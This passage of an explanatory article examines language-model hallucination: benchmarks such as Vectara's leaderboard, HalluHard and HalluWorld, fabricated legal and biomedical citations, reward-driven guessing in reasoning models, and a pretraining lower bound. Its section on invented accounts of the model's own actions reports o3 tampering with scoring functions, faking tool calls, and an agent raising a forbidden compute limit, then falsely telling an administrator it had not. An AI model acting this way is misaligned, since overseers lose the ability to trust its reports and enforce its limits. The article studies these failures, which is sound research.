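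Flash-Lite's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is harder to explain. Summarizing a document does not require knowledge of its subject, so a large model loses its main advantage. A large model may also be more inclined to add background facts that the document lacks. Reasoning training may matter too, since Vectara found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek V3.

By May 2026 the leaderboard covered more than 100 models and used a newer detector, HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. Voss gives hallucination rates for July of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for an unspecified Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the 3.3% figure probably belongs to Flash-Lite. Voss describes these as results for simple summarization, a description that fits the old documents better than the new ones.

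Vectara also sells hallucination detection, so its choice of judge deserves some scrutiny. Tamber and colleagues, who include Vectara staff, acknowledge the limits of current detectors. They built a second leaderboard around FaithJudge, a large language model that judges each response using hallucinations labelled by people. The leaderboard covers question answering and turning data into text, as well as summaries.

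A test that checks only for unsupported statements favours models that write very little. Copying the first sentence of an article, for example, would produce a faithful but nearly useless summary. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, has 1,719 prompts that each combine a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. To avoid rewarding such summaries, judge models first reject responses that do not adequately fulfil the request, and then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining ones. Google averages the verdicts of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because a model may favour its own output.

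The best model at launch, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. The remaining 16.4% includes inadequate answers as well as unsupported ones, so it is not a hallucination rate as Vectara defines it.

### HalluHard: long answers that must cite their sources

HalluHard tests models in conversations closer to ordinary use, where they have to support what they write. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness at a mechanic's assault trial may testify that, the night before, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

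After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, for a total of three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 conversations in each of the three non-programming domains and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per domain. They ran all 200 programming conversations.

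A judge built on GPT-5-mini then checks each claim. It searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDF files, selects the most relevant passages (up to about 1,500 words) and decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA contains "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time.

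Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for software that does not exist, such as an invented package or a function that a real package lacks. A response with even one such item counts as a hallucination.

| Hallucination rate | Average | Programming | Medical | Research | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
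| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from 60% to 30%, the lowest of any configuration. With search, the model's rate fell by almost two thirds on medical guidelines but rose by two or three points on programming, as did GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases. Both increases could be due to chance.

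The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the 30% as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. That overstates the result, because a claim fails if the cited source does not support it, even if the claim is true and another source would support it. An 84% failure rate on research questions without search therefore mostly shows how badly models cite detailed papers from memory, and does not mean that 84% of their statements are false. The 30% average also combines failure rates for individual claims with failure rates for whole programming responses.

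### Real sources, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues reported reference errors and unsupported content separately for research questions. With search, Opus 4.5's reference errors fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The two categories overlap, because a nonexistent source cannot support anything. The third column below is the total hallucination rate minus the reference errors, which leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it does not support.

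| Research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, almost all of the improvement came from better references. The share of claims that cited a real source but misreported it fell only from 47.2% to 46.2%. Some of these claims probably improved, while others that used to have a wrong reference now cited a real source and misreported it. With Opus 4.5, this kind of error fell by half but still made up about three quarters of the model's remaining hallucinations.

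Part of the gap between the two models may come from the sources they chose. Claude cited more encyclopedias, and GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. They may therefore have written about a paper after seeing only its abstract or a short extract, while the judge could open the PDF and find that a detail was missing from it. A search tool that reads whole papers would probably prevent some of these errors without any change to the model.

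The judge is also less reliable on content than on references. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content decisions, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An error of this size could shift a 30% rate by several points in either direction, but it could not produce the drop from 84% to 30%.

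### Longer conversations, larger models and obscure facts

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the domains that required citations. Each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Rates fell in programming, where conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to hallucinate.

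Larger and newer models generally did better. Without extended reasoning, OpenAI's average error rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full-size GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Reasoning helped only some models. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest effort, although it was higher at medium effort (33.5%) than at low effort (28.8%). Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Opus 4.5 cited 1,073 different references at high effort and 734 at low effort, so extra reasoning led it to write more claims without making the average claim more reliable.

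Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. The proposed explanation is that an obscure work leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but not enough to make the guess correct. If so, asking about specialist literature would be riskier than asking about something that doesn't exist.

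### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,184 court cases

Invented references are among the easiest hallucinations to prove, because anyone can look for the cited work and find nothing. Courts provide the longest public record of them. In 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

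Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls thinking at the time that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but it did not. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. The table shows its growth across four dated counts, and the last column gives the average number of new cases per day between counts.

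| Date of count | Cases | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first count comes from Willison and covers 12 countries. The next two come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The latest comes from the legal technology vendor Vaquill and includes 1,492 cases in the United States.

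The total keeps rising, but the database grew no faster between June and October 2026 than in the five months before. This may mean the problem has levelled off, or it may equally reflect how quickly judges rule and how quickly one researcher can add their rulings, including old ones discovered late.

The database counts only decisions confirming that a party used hallucinated material. It therefore omits invented cases that opposing counsel and the judge both miss, as well as those a lawyer deletes before filing. It cannot be used to calculate a hallucination rate without the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI.

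Entries also distinguish invented cases from real ones that a party misrepresented. HalluHard draws the same distinction between a wrong reference and unsupported content. For *Munir*, a British immigration appeal, Charlotin records one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. Looking up the case names would have exposed only one of the five errors. The tribunal referred the lawyer to the profession's regulator.

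Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that such filings continued despite standing orders from courts, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

### Invented references in medical journals

Scientific papers allow a better estimate because researchers can count all the references, not just the ones somebody noticed. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of four large databases contained the title. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that 4,046 references in 2,810 papers failed this test.

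Only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated overall, but the rate began to rise quickly in mid-2024. It went from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 to 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rely, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

In a separate study in *PNAS*, researchers in the United States and Finland found more than 1,100 suspected fake references in half a million papers from almost the same period, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*. They also saw the rate rise. Over the whole period, it averaged about 22 per 10,000 papers, compared with 16 in Topaz's audit.

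Neither study proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz's team thinks language models are the likely cause but also considers paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated research) and changes in how databases index papers. The timing fits language models fairly well. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so a rise in 2024 is plausible after allowing time for researchers to adopt the tool and write their papers.

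CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that an AI app Topaz was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation. The citation passed several rounds of peer review before an editor caught it.

### The Stanford retest

Fabricated references were becoming more common in print, but the newest models rarely produced them in tests. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, tried to find every work it cited, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations when given the same prompts.

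*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) tested three models by asking them for studies on a shoulder condition. It counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%.

Queen and Zou, both at Stanford University, repeated the citation test and 49 others from well-known publications. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to each effect. They counted an effect as "expired" if its estimated size at the end of September 2026 was a fifth or less of the size in the original publication. By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, including the one on fabricated citations. Another 17 had weakened, eight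 had persisted and three had become stronger.

An "expired" effect can still occur. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a model could invent one citation in nine and still fall within the limit. Queen and Zou also note that a finding can expire while individual models still show it strongly, and that some models still fabricate citations. The findings on hallucination in niche domains and on invented software packages had only weakened.

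UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out that the analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, replies in effect that months of peer review would probably have made the results stale. Both points are fair. Anyone can easily check the finding on citations by sending the published prompts to a current model and looking up the works it cites.

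The evidence supports only the conclusion that the newest models rarely invent references when they are free to choose what to cite, which is narrower than the headlines. In HalluHard, which requires a source for each factual claim, Opus 4.5 without search gave wrong references for 38.6% of its claims on research questions. This is compatible with the literature-review result, because a model writing a general review can choose works it remembers well, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from little-cited papers. The models in the two tests also differ in age by most of a year.

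### How incidents can rise while the rate falls

The number of known incidents depends on how often people ask models for references as well as on how often the models invent them. It can be written as a product:

known incidents = references requested × share invented × share that users fail to remove × share that someone later detects

If the share of references that are invented fell from 55% to 5% while people requested 30 times as many references, incidents would nearly triple, assuming the other two factors stayed the same.

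The share of references that are invented is also an average over all the models in use, and many people do not use the newest ones. If 90% of references come from a model that invents 1% of them and 10% come from an older or cheaper model that invents 40%, the average is 4.9%, and the second model produces about four fifths of the fakes. According to UA.News, Topaz similarly attributes the rise in papers to more people using language models, including older ones.

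Users may also check less carefully as models improve. A lawyer who finds a fake among the first three citations will look up the rest, but after seeing a hundred correct ones, the lawyer may stop checking. This is a guess, and it can't be tested with any of the counts.

Wider detection could explain some of the growth in court cases, since judges now know what to look for and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker from his database. But wider detection cannot explain the growth in Topaz's audit, which applied the same test to papers from every year, so fabricated references did become more common in the biomedical literature.

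That increase doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because the audit ends before the newest models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, appeared. Given the usual publishing delay, papers from February 2026 were mostly submitted to journals in the second half of 2025, and any effect of the new models on published references would only begin to show in papers from late 2026 onwards.

Automated checks may reduce the number of invented references in print even if authors keep using older models. Many publishers now run software that looks for fakes, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. A program can look up a title in seconds, but somebody has to read a real source to find out whether it supports a claim. The two students who checked about 120 claims for HalluHard needed around ten hours because they first had to understand the papers.

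## Why some reasoning models made more errors

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They did better than the earlier o1 on some kinds of programming and mathematics, but on OpenAI's own test of facts about people, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 and o4-mini three times as often. Unlike ordinary models, reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and their developers have usually trained them with rewards for correct final answers. Either difference could raise the error rate, but most of the evidence suggests that the rewards are responsible.

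### o1, o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA

The figures come from the system card that OpenAI (2025) published with the two models. PersonQA is an internal set of questions about people, with publicly available facts as reference answers. The card also gives results on SimpleQA, the public test of short factual questions.

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
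| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI doesn't state whether the models could search the web. They probably couldn't, since models with search get 90% or more of SimpleQA right.

In the card, OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result to its size, because smaller models contain less knowledge about the world. OpenAI observes that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more correct claims and more false ones. It adds that finding the cause will take more research.

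On PersonQA, o3 attempted far more questions than o1 did, but the exact abstention rates depend on how OpenAI calculated its hallucination rate, which it barely defines. The rate is probably the share of all questions that a model got wrong. That would mean o4-mini abstained on 1% of SimpleQA questions, which matches OpenAI's later figures. It can't be the conditional rate (wrong answers as a share of responses that were not correct), because o4-mini's conditional rate on SimpleQA was 99% in those later figures, while its reported hallucination rate was 79%. If the rate is a share of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% of PersonQA questions, o3 on 8% and o4-mini on 16%. If OpenAI instead divided by attempted answers only, those abstention rates would be about 44%, 12% and 31%.

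Taking the first reading, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. We can split the change in error rate into knowledge and guessing, as with the AA-Omniscience results. From o1 to o3, greater knowledge lowered the error rate by about 7 points and more frequent guessing raised it by about 24. From o1 to o4-mini, lesser knowledge added about 6 points and more frequent guessing about 26. o4-mini's lesser knowledge therefore accounts for only about a fifth of its extra errors, though lucky guesses raise its accuracy and so somewhat overstate its knowledge. Press reports also put the PersonQA error rate of o3-mini, another small reasoning model, at 14.8%, slightly below o1's.

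Models that do not reason at length also vary widely on this test. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), a news article, gives PersonQA rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, both from an earlier OpenAI system card. So o3 did about as badly as GPT-4o, and o1 did better than both non-reasoning models. The April 2025 result was surprising mostly because o3 answered less cautiously than o1.

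Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details about PersonQA, and doubted that one internal score deserved dozens of headlines. Outsiders still can't check PersonQA's questions or grading. They can check the SimpleQA results, which show the same shift on a smaller scale. Per 100 questions, o3 got two more right and seven more wrong than o1, and it almost stopped abstaining.

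### How outcome rewards favour an answer

OpenAI trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It has not published the reward rules, but the general method is public, and its basic version has four steps.

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics.
2. The model writes a chain of thought and a final answer for each problem, often several times over.
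3. The program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. It doesn't mark the chain of thought.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Developers repeat these steps many times to maximize the average reward. A model that has probability p of answering correctly earns p on average by answering and 0 by writing "I don't know". Answering therefore earns more whenever p is above zero, and the same when p is zero.

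Suppose a model responds to one hard problem eight times. It gets the answer right twice and wrong four times, and it abstains twice. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. A common form of the algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, so the right answers score +0.75 each and the other responses score −0.25 each. The six attempts total 2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = +0.5, and the two abstentions total −0.5. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to attempt the problem next time, even though it was wrong twice as often as it was right.

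The same thing happens whenever at least one attempt is right and at least one response abstains. If every attempt is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model isn't adjusted, so this kind of training doesn't discourage hopeless guesses either. The choice of problems adds to the effect. Competition problems have answers, so training only on them never includes a question for which abstaining is the right response.

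### What this training does to abstention

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding correct answers. Before and after the training, they gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematics word problems, 1,032 factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, and 246 competition problems that another model had made unsolvable and people had checked. With each question, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

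After the training, all four models abstained less often on all three sets, and none abstained on more than 16% of any set. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before the training and 8% after. The decline extended beyond mathematics to factual questions unrelated to the training problems.

In one of the altered problems, somebody erases one number from a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. The solver has to use the average of the remaining numbers to work out which one was erased, but Song and colleagues had removed the information about where the row starts. A model with the ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

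They then repeated the same training but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same Qwen model now abstained on 85% of the word problems and 99% of the factual questions. It still reasoned before answering, so reasoning had not prevented it from abstaining. The smallest of the four models, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed, abstaining on only 4% of the word problems.

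The 99% is probably less impressive than it looks. All the answerable questions were mathematical, so the results cannot show whether the model recognized unanswerable factual questions or had started to abstain from factual questions in general. The study also counted a response as an abstention only if it contained the exact words "I don't know", so a model that explained what was missing without using those words would have got no credit.

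In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations as abstentions. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some that leave out essential information. For example, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give and states the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. The team also made standard mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

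AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate. Often they invented the missing information and then solved the problem. A small model judged whether each answer counted as an abstention, and it agreed with people on 88% of a sample. That is accurate enough to detect a drop of this size, but not to compare models that score within a few points of each other.

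This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it may appear, because neither s1.1 nor the distilled R1 went through outcome-reward training itself. Their developers fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models, so they may have learned from those examples to always give an answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues' test of Tülu 3 is better suited to the question because the developers of this open model released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during training on example conversations and people's preferences, then declined when the developers added reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during training on example conversations, possibly because the examples contained few such questions. Stages before reinforcement learning can therefore also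 reduce abstention.

The questions in both studies had no answer, whereas PersonQA's questions have answers that a model may not know. Applying the results to o3 assumes that a model responds to both kinds of question in the same way. That assumption is reasonable because the reward rule gives no credit for abstaining in either case, but neither study tested it.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If the doubt is already in the chain of thought, the failure occurs between the reasoning and the final answer, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

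### More claims in each answer

OpenAI's remark about "more claims overall" could mean that o3 attempts more questions or that it makes more statements in each answer. The PersonQA figures suggest that it attempts more questions. On tests of long answers, the number of statements also matters, to a degree that depends on how the test counts them.

In HalluHard, extra reasoning led Claude Opus 4.5 to make more claims at about the same hallucination rate, so readers would have seen more false or unsupported claims in total. On a test like Vectara's, which fails a whole summary for one unsupported statement, making more claims would also raise the rate.

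Longer answers can make a reasoning model look worse on some tests even if the same share of its statements is wrong. But length cannot explain much of o3's result on SimpleQA, where answers are short and each question gets one grade.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the additions that were true

R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did badly at summarizing documents, a task that requires no recall. In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara reports that its hallucination detector, HHEM, flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of those by V3, R1's non-reasoning predecessor.

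The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Vectara also scored the summaries with pairs of general-purpose language models, following the method of Google's FACTS Grounding. R1's hallucination rate was then between 3.1% and 4.4%, and V3's between 2.0% and 3.0%. HHEM gave OpenAI's o1 a higher rate than GPT-4o (2.4% against 1.5%), but the general-purpose judges consistently gave it a lower one.

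Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes an experiment that separates R1's reasoning from its writing. Vectara put R1's chain of thought for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it when writing the summary.

| Who wrote the summary | Hallucination rate (HHEM) |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
| V3, given R1's chain of thought | 3.3% |
| V3, told to think step by step | 1.5% |

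V3's rate of unsupported statements fell slightly when it was given R1's chain of thought, and fell further when it did its own reasoning. If the chain of thought had been the source of R1's unsupported statements, V3 should have copied some of them into its summaries.

Vectara then chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries, and had five people read both. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. But 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were harmless additions that general knowledge supports. For example, an article described police finding "plants" in a grow house, and R1 called it a "cannabis" grow house. Without these harmless cases, R1 had 13 summaries with hallucinations and V3 had 12.

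The 50 articles were unusual by design, so these proportions do not apply to all of R1's summaries, but they do suggest why the judges disagreed. A general-purpose model with a simple prompt agreed with the human readers on only 14% of R1's summaries, apparently because it did not flag the true additions. Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that its detector flags these additions, but the human labels support that claim here.

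R1 mainly erred by adding background facts when it should have kept to the source, which is a reason to avoid it for tasks such as summarizing a contract. But this is a different fault from answering questions about people without knowing the answers, and the two may have different causes. Vectara can only guess that something in R1's training produced the habit. Reasoning models as a group do not share it to the same degree. The news article on o3 reports that o3-mini, at high effort, had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on a leaderboard of summaries, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o.

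### Invented accounts of the model's own actions

Models that use tools can also make false statements about their own work. A tool call is a request to run a program, search the web or open a file, and o3 can make one in the middle of its chain of thought. Transluce, a research lab, found that o3 sometimes reported actions it had never taken. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a commentary on the model, speculates that OpenAI's training rewarded successful tool calls and that this taught o3 to produce fake ones.

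Under outcome rewards, a response can falsely claim to have run a calculation and still earn the full reward if its final number is right, because the program that grades it checks only that number.

Outside testers quoted in OpenAI's system card saw o3 exploit its scoring in other ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that o3 cheated like this in about 1% of its task attempts. When asked to speed up a program for a graphics processor, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the functions that measured running time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave an agent a job with a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one.

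The agent's reply to the administrator falsely described its own actions, but it was probably not a confabulation, since the model presumably still had a record of what it had done. Transluce's cases are closer to confabulation because the model filled a gap with an action that never happened. Rewards for tool use are a plausible cause, but this is a guess until somebody trains the same model with and without them. This explanation also says little about errors on PersonQA, which asks about people's lives, not the model's work.

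### Later reasoning models did better

OpenAI's next reasoning models made fewer errors than o3 and o4-mini. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of the questions wrong, compared with 51% for o3. Roughly half of the improvement came from more correct answers and half from abstaining more often.

The small models changed more. On the same test, gpt-5-thinking-mini was almost as accurate as o4-mini but gave about a third as many wrong answers, because it abstained far more often. Both models write a chain of thought before answering, so reasoning alone cannot explain why o4-mini guessed so much more. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, guessed just as readily as o4-mini.

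Reasoning helped some models on HalluHard as well. Fan and colleagues conclude that effective thinking reduces hallucination, but more effort does not necessarily reduce it further. For example, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate by five points, while the level of effort hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5's rate on legal questions.

These results show that reasoning does not always increase hallucination. They are weaker evidence that reasoning reduces it, because new model generations also have new training data and post-training.

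### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models let the user switch extended reasoning off, and comparing the same model with and without it removes most of those other differences. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two Claude models in *HalluWorld*, using simulated grid worlds of rooms, doors and objects. The model reads a description of what is visible and answers questions about it. The simulator holds the true state of the world, so a program can mark every answer without a human or model judge. The benchmark has 839 grid questions, and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

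| Type of question | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Remembering earlier observations | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Predicting the effects of actions | 20.1% | 25.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Recognizing what cannot be known | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Combining several observations | 4.6% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
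| All questions | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 7.7% |

With reasoning on, the overall error rate rose by half a point in both models, which is too little to count as a real difference. Two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Both models more than halved their errors in reading the scene, but they made four or five points more errors in predicting how fires, floods and pressure plates would behave. The increase is odd because prediction takes several steps, and reasoning should help with that. Some of the harder levels include notice-boards that contradict what the model has observed, and models tended to rely on the boards. Longer reasoning may have given them more chances to do so, but the averages do not show whether it did.

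The row most relevant to abstention, on recognizing what cannot be known, did not change for either model. However, most errors in these worlds are failures to read or work out something in the prompt, so we can learn little from them about questions that depend on memory.

Two other comparisons vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's chain of thought at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and then forced it to answer. Longer reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, its abstention rate stayed level for one set of mathematics problems and fell for another. The distilled R1 showed the same trend, while tests with o1's effort setting gave mixed results. On AA-Omniscience, a test of recall, GPT-5.2 gave six more right answers and seven more wrong ones per 100 questions at its highest effort than at medium effort.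 The change from o1 to o3 was similar but much larger.

When training has already inclined a model to answer, a longer chain of thought may give it more chances to reach something it can offer as an answer.

### Reasoning or rewards

Changing the training problems had a much larger effect than switching reasoning on. Switching reasoning on changed the Claude models' overall error rates by half a point and GPT-5.2's average on HalluHard by five points. Changing a tenth of the training problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the word problems from 8% to 85%. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide enough to make the rewards a much more likely explanation than the chain of thought for why a model stops abstaining.

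It is less certain that outcome rewards explain o3's errors in particular. OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning, yet o1 abstained on more than a third of the PersonQA questions, so outcome rewards alone do not determine how often a model abstains. OpenAI may have used more of this training for o3, chosen different problems, or done less afterwards to restore abstention, but it has not disclosed enough to tell which. PersonQA scores for o3 from before and after its reinforcement learning would do much to settle whether that training caused the errors, and OpenAI could publish them without releasing the model, the training data or the test.

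## The argument that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable

Post-training can make a model guess more or less often, but it starts from a pretrained model that already produces falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that pretraining would cause some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in *Nature* in April 2026 to cover questions, abstentions and a wider range of errors. Both papers prove a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, those that nobody can work out from other facts.

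Pretraining optimizes a language model to predict text, but people then use the model to write. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. But a program that writes whole sentences like this one by choosing likely words will mostly write false ones, because far more sentences of this kind are false than true.

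### Using a language model to label statements

The 2026 proof connects writing true statements to the simpler task of recognizing them. It uses an imaginary quiz in which the task is to label plausible statements as valid or as errors. Half the statements are valid, and they appear with the same relative frequencies as in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half are errors picked at random.

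Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a threshold, the statement gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets the label "error". Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

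- The error rate is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of quiz statements that the model labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of possible valid statements, including abstentions, and |E| is the number of possible errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

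The proof treats the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. Errors make up half the quiz, so the quiz presents that error with a probability of 1/(2|E|). The model therefore generates the error more than twice as often as the quiz presents it.

Now suppose the model labels some valid statements as errors, and that these mistakes make up 10% of the quiz. Valid statements fill only half the quiz, so the mislabeled ones make up 20% of real text. They all lie below the threshold, so if δ is zero, 20% of the model's output must lie below it too. Valid statements can account for very little of that 20%, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

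A small example shows how close the theorem's bound can come to the true error rate. Suppose a text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to come up. Ignoring leap years, 1,000 of the possible statements about their birthdays are true and 364,000 are false. A model has memorized 800 of the birthdays. It writes about the other 200 people as often as the text does, but picks their dates at random.

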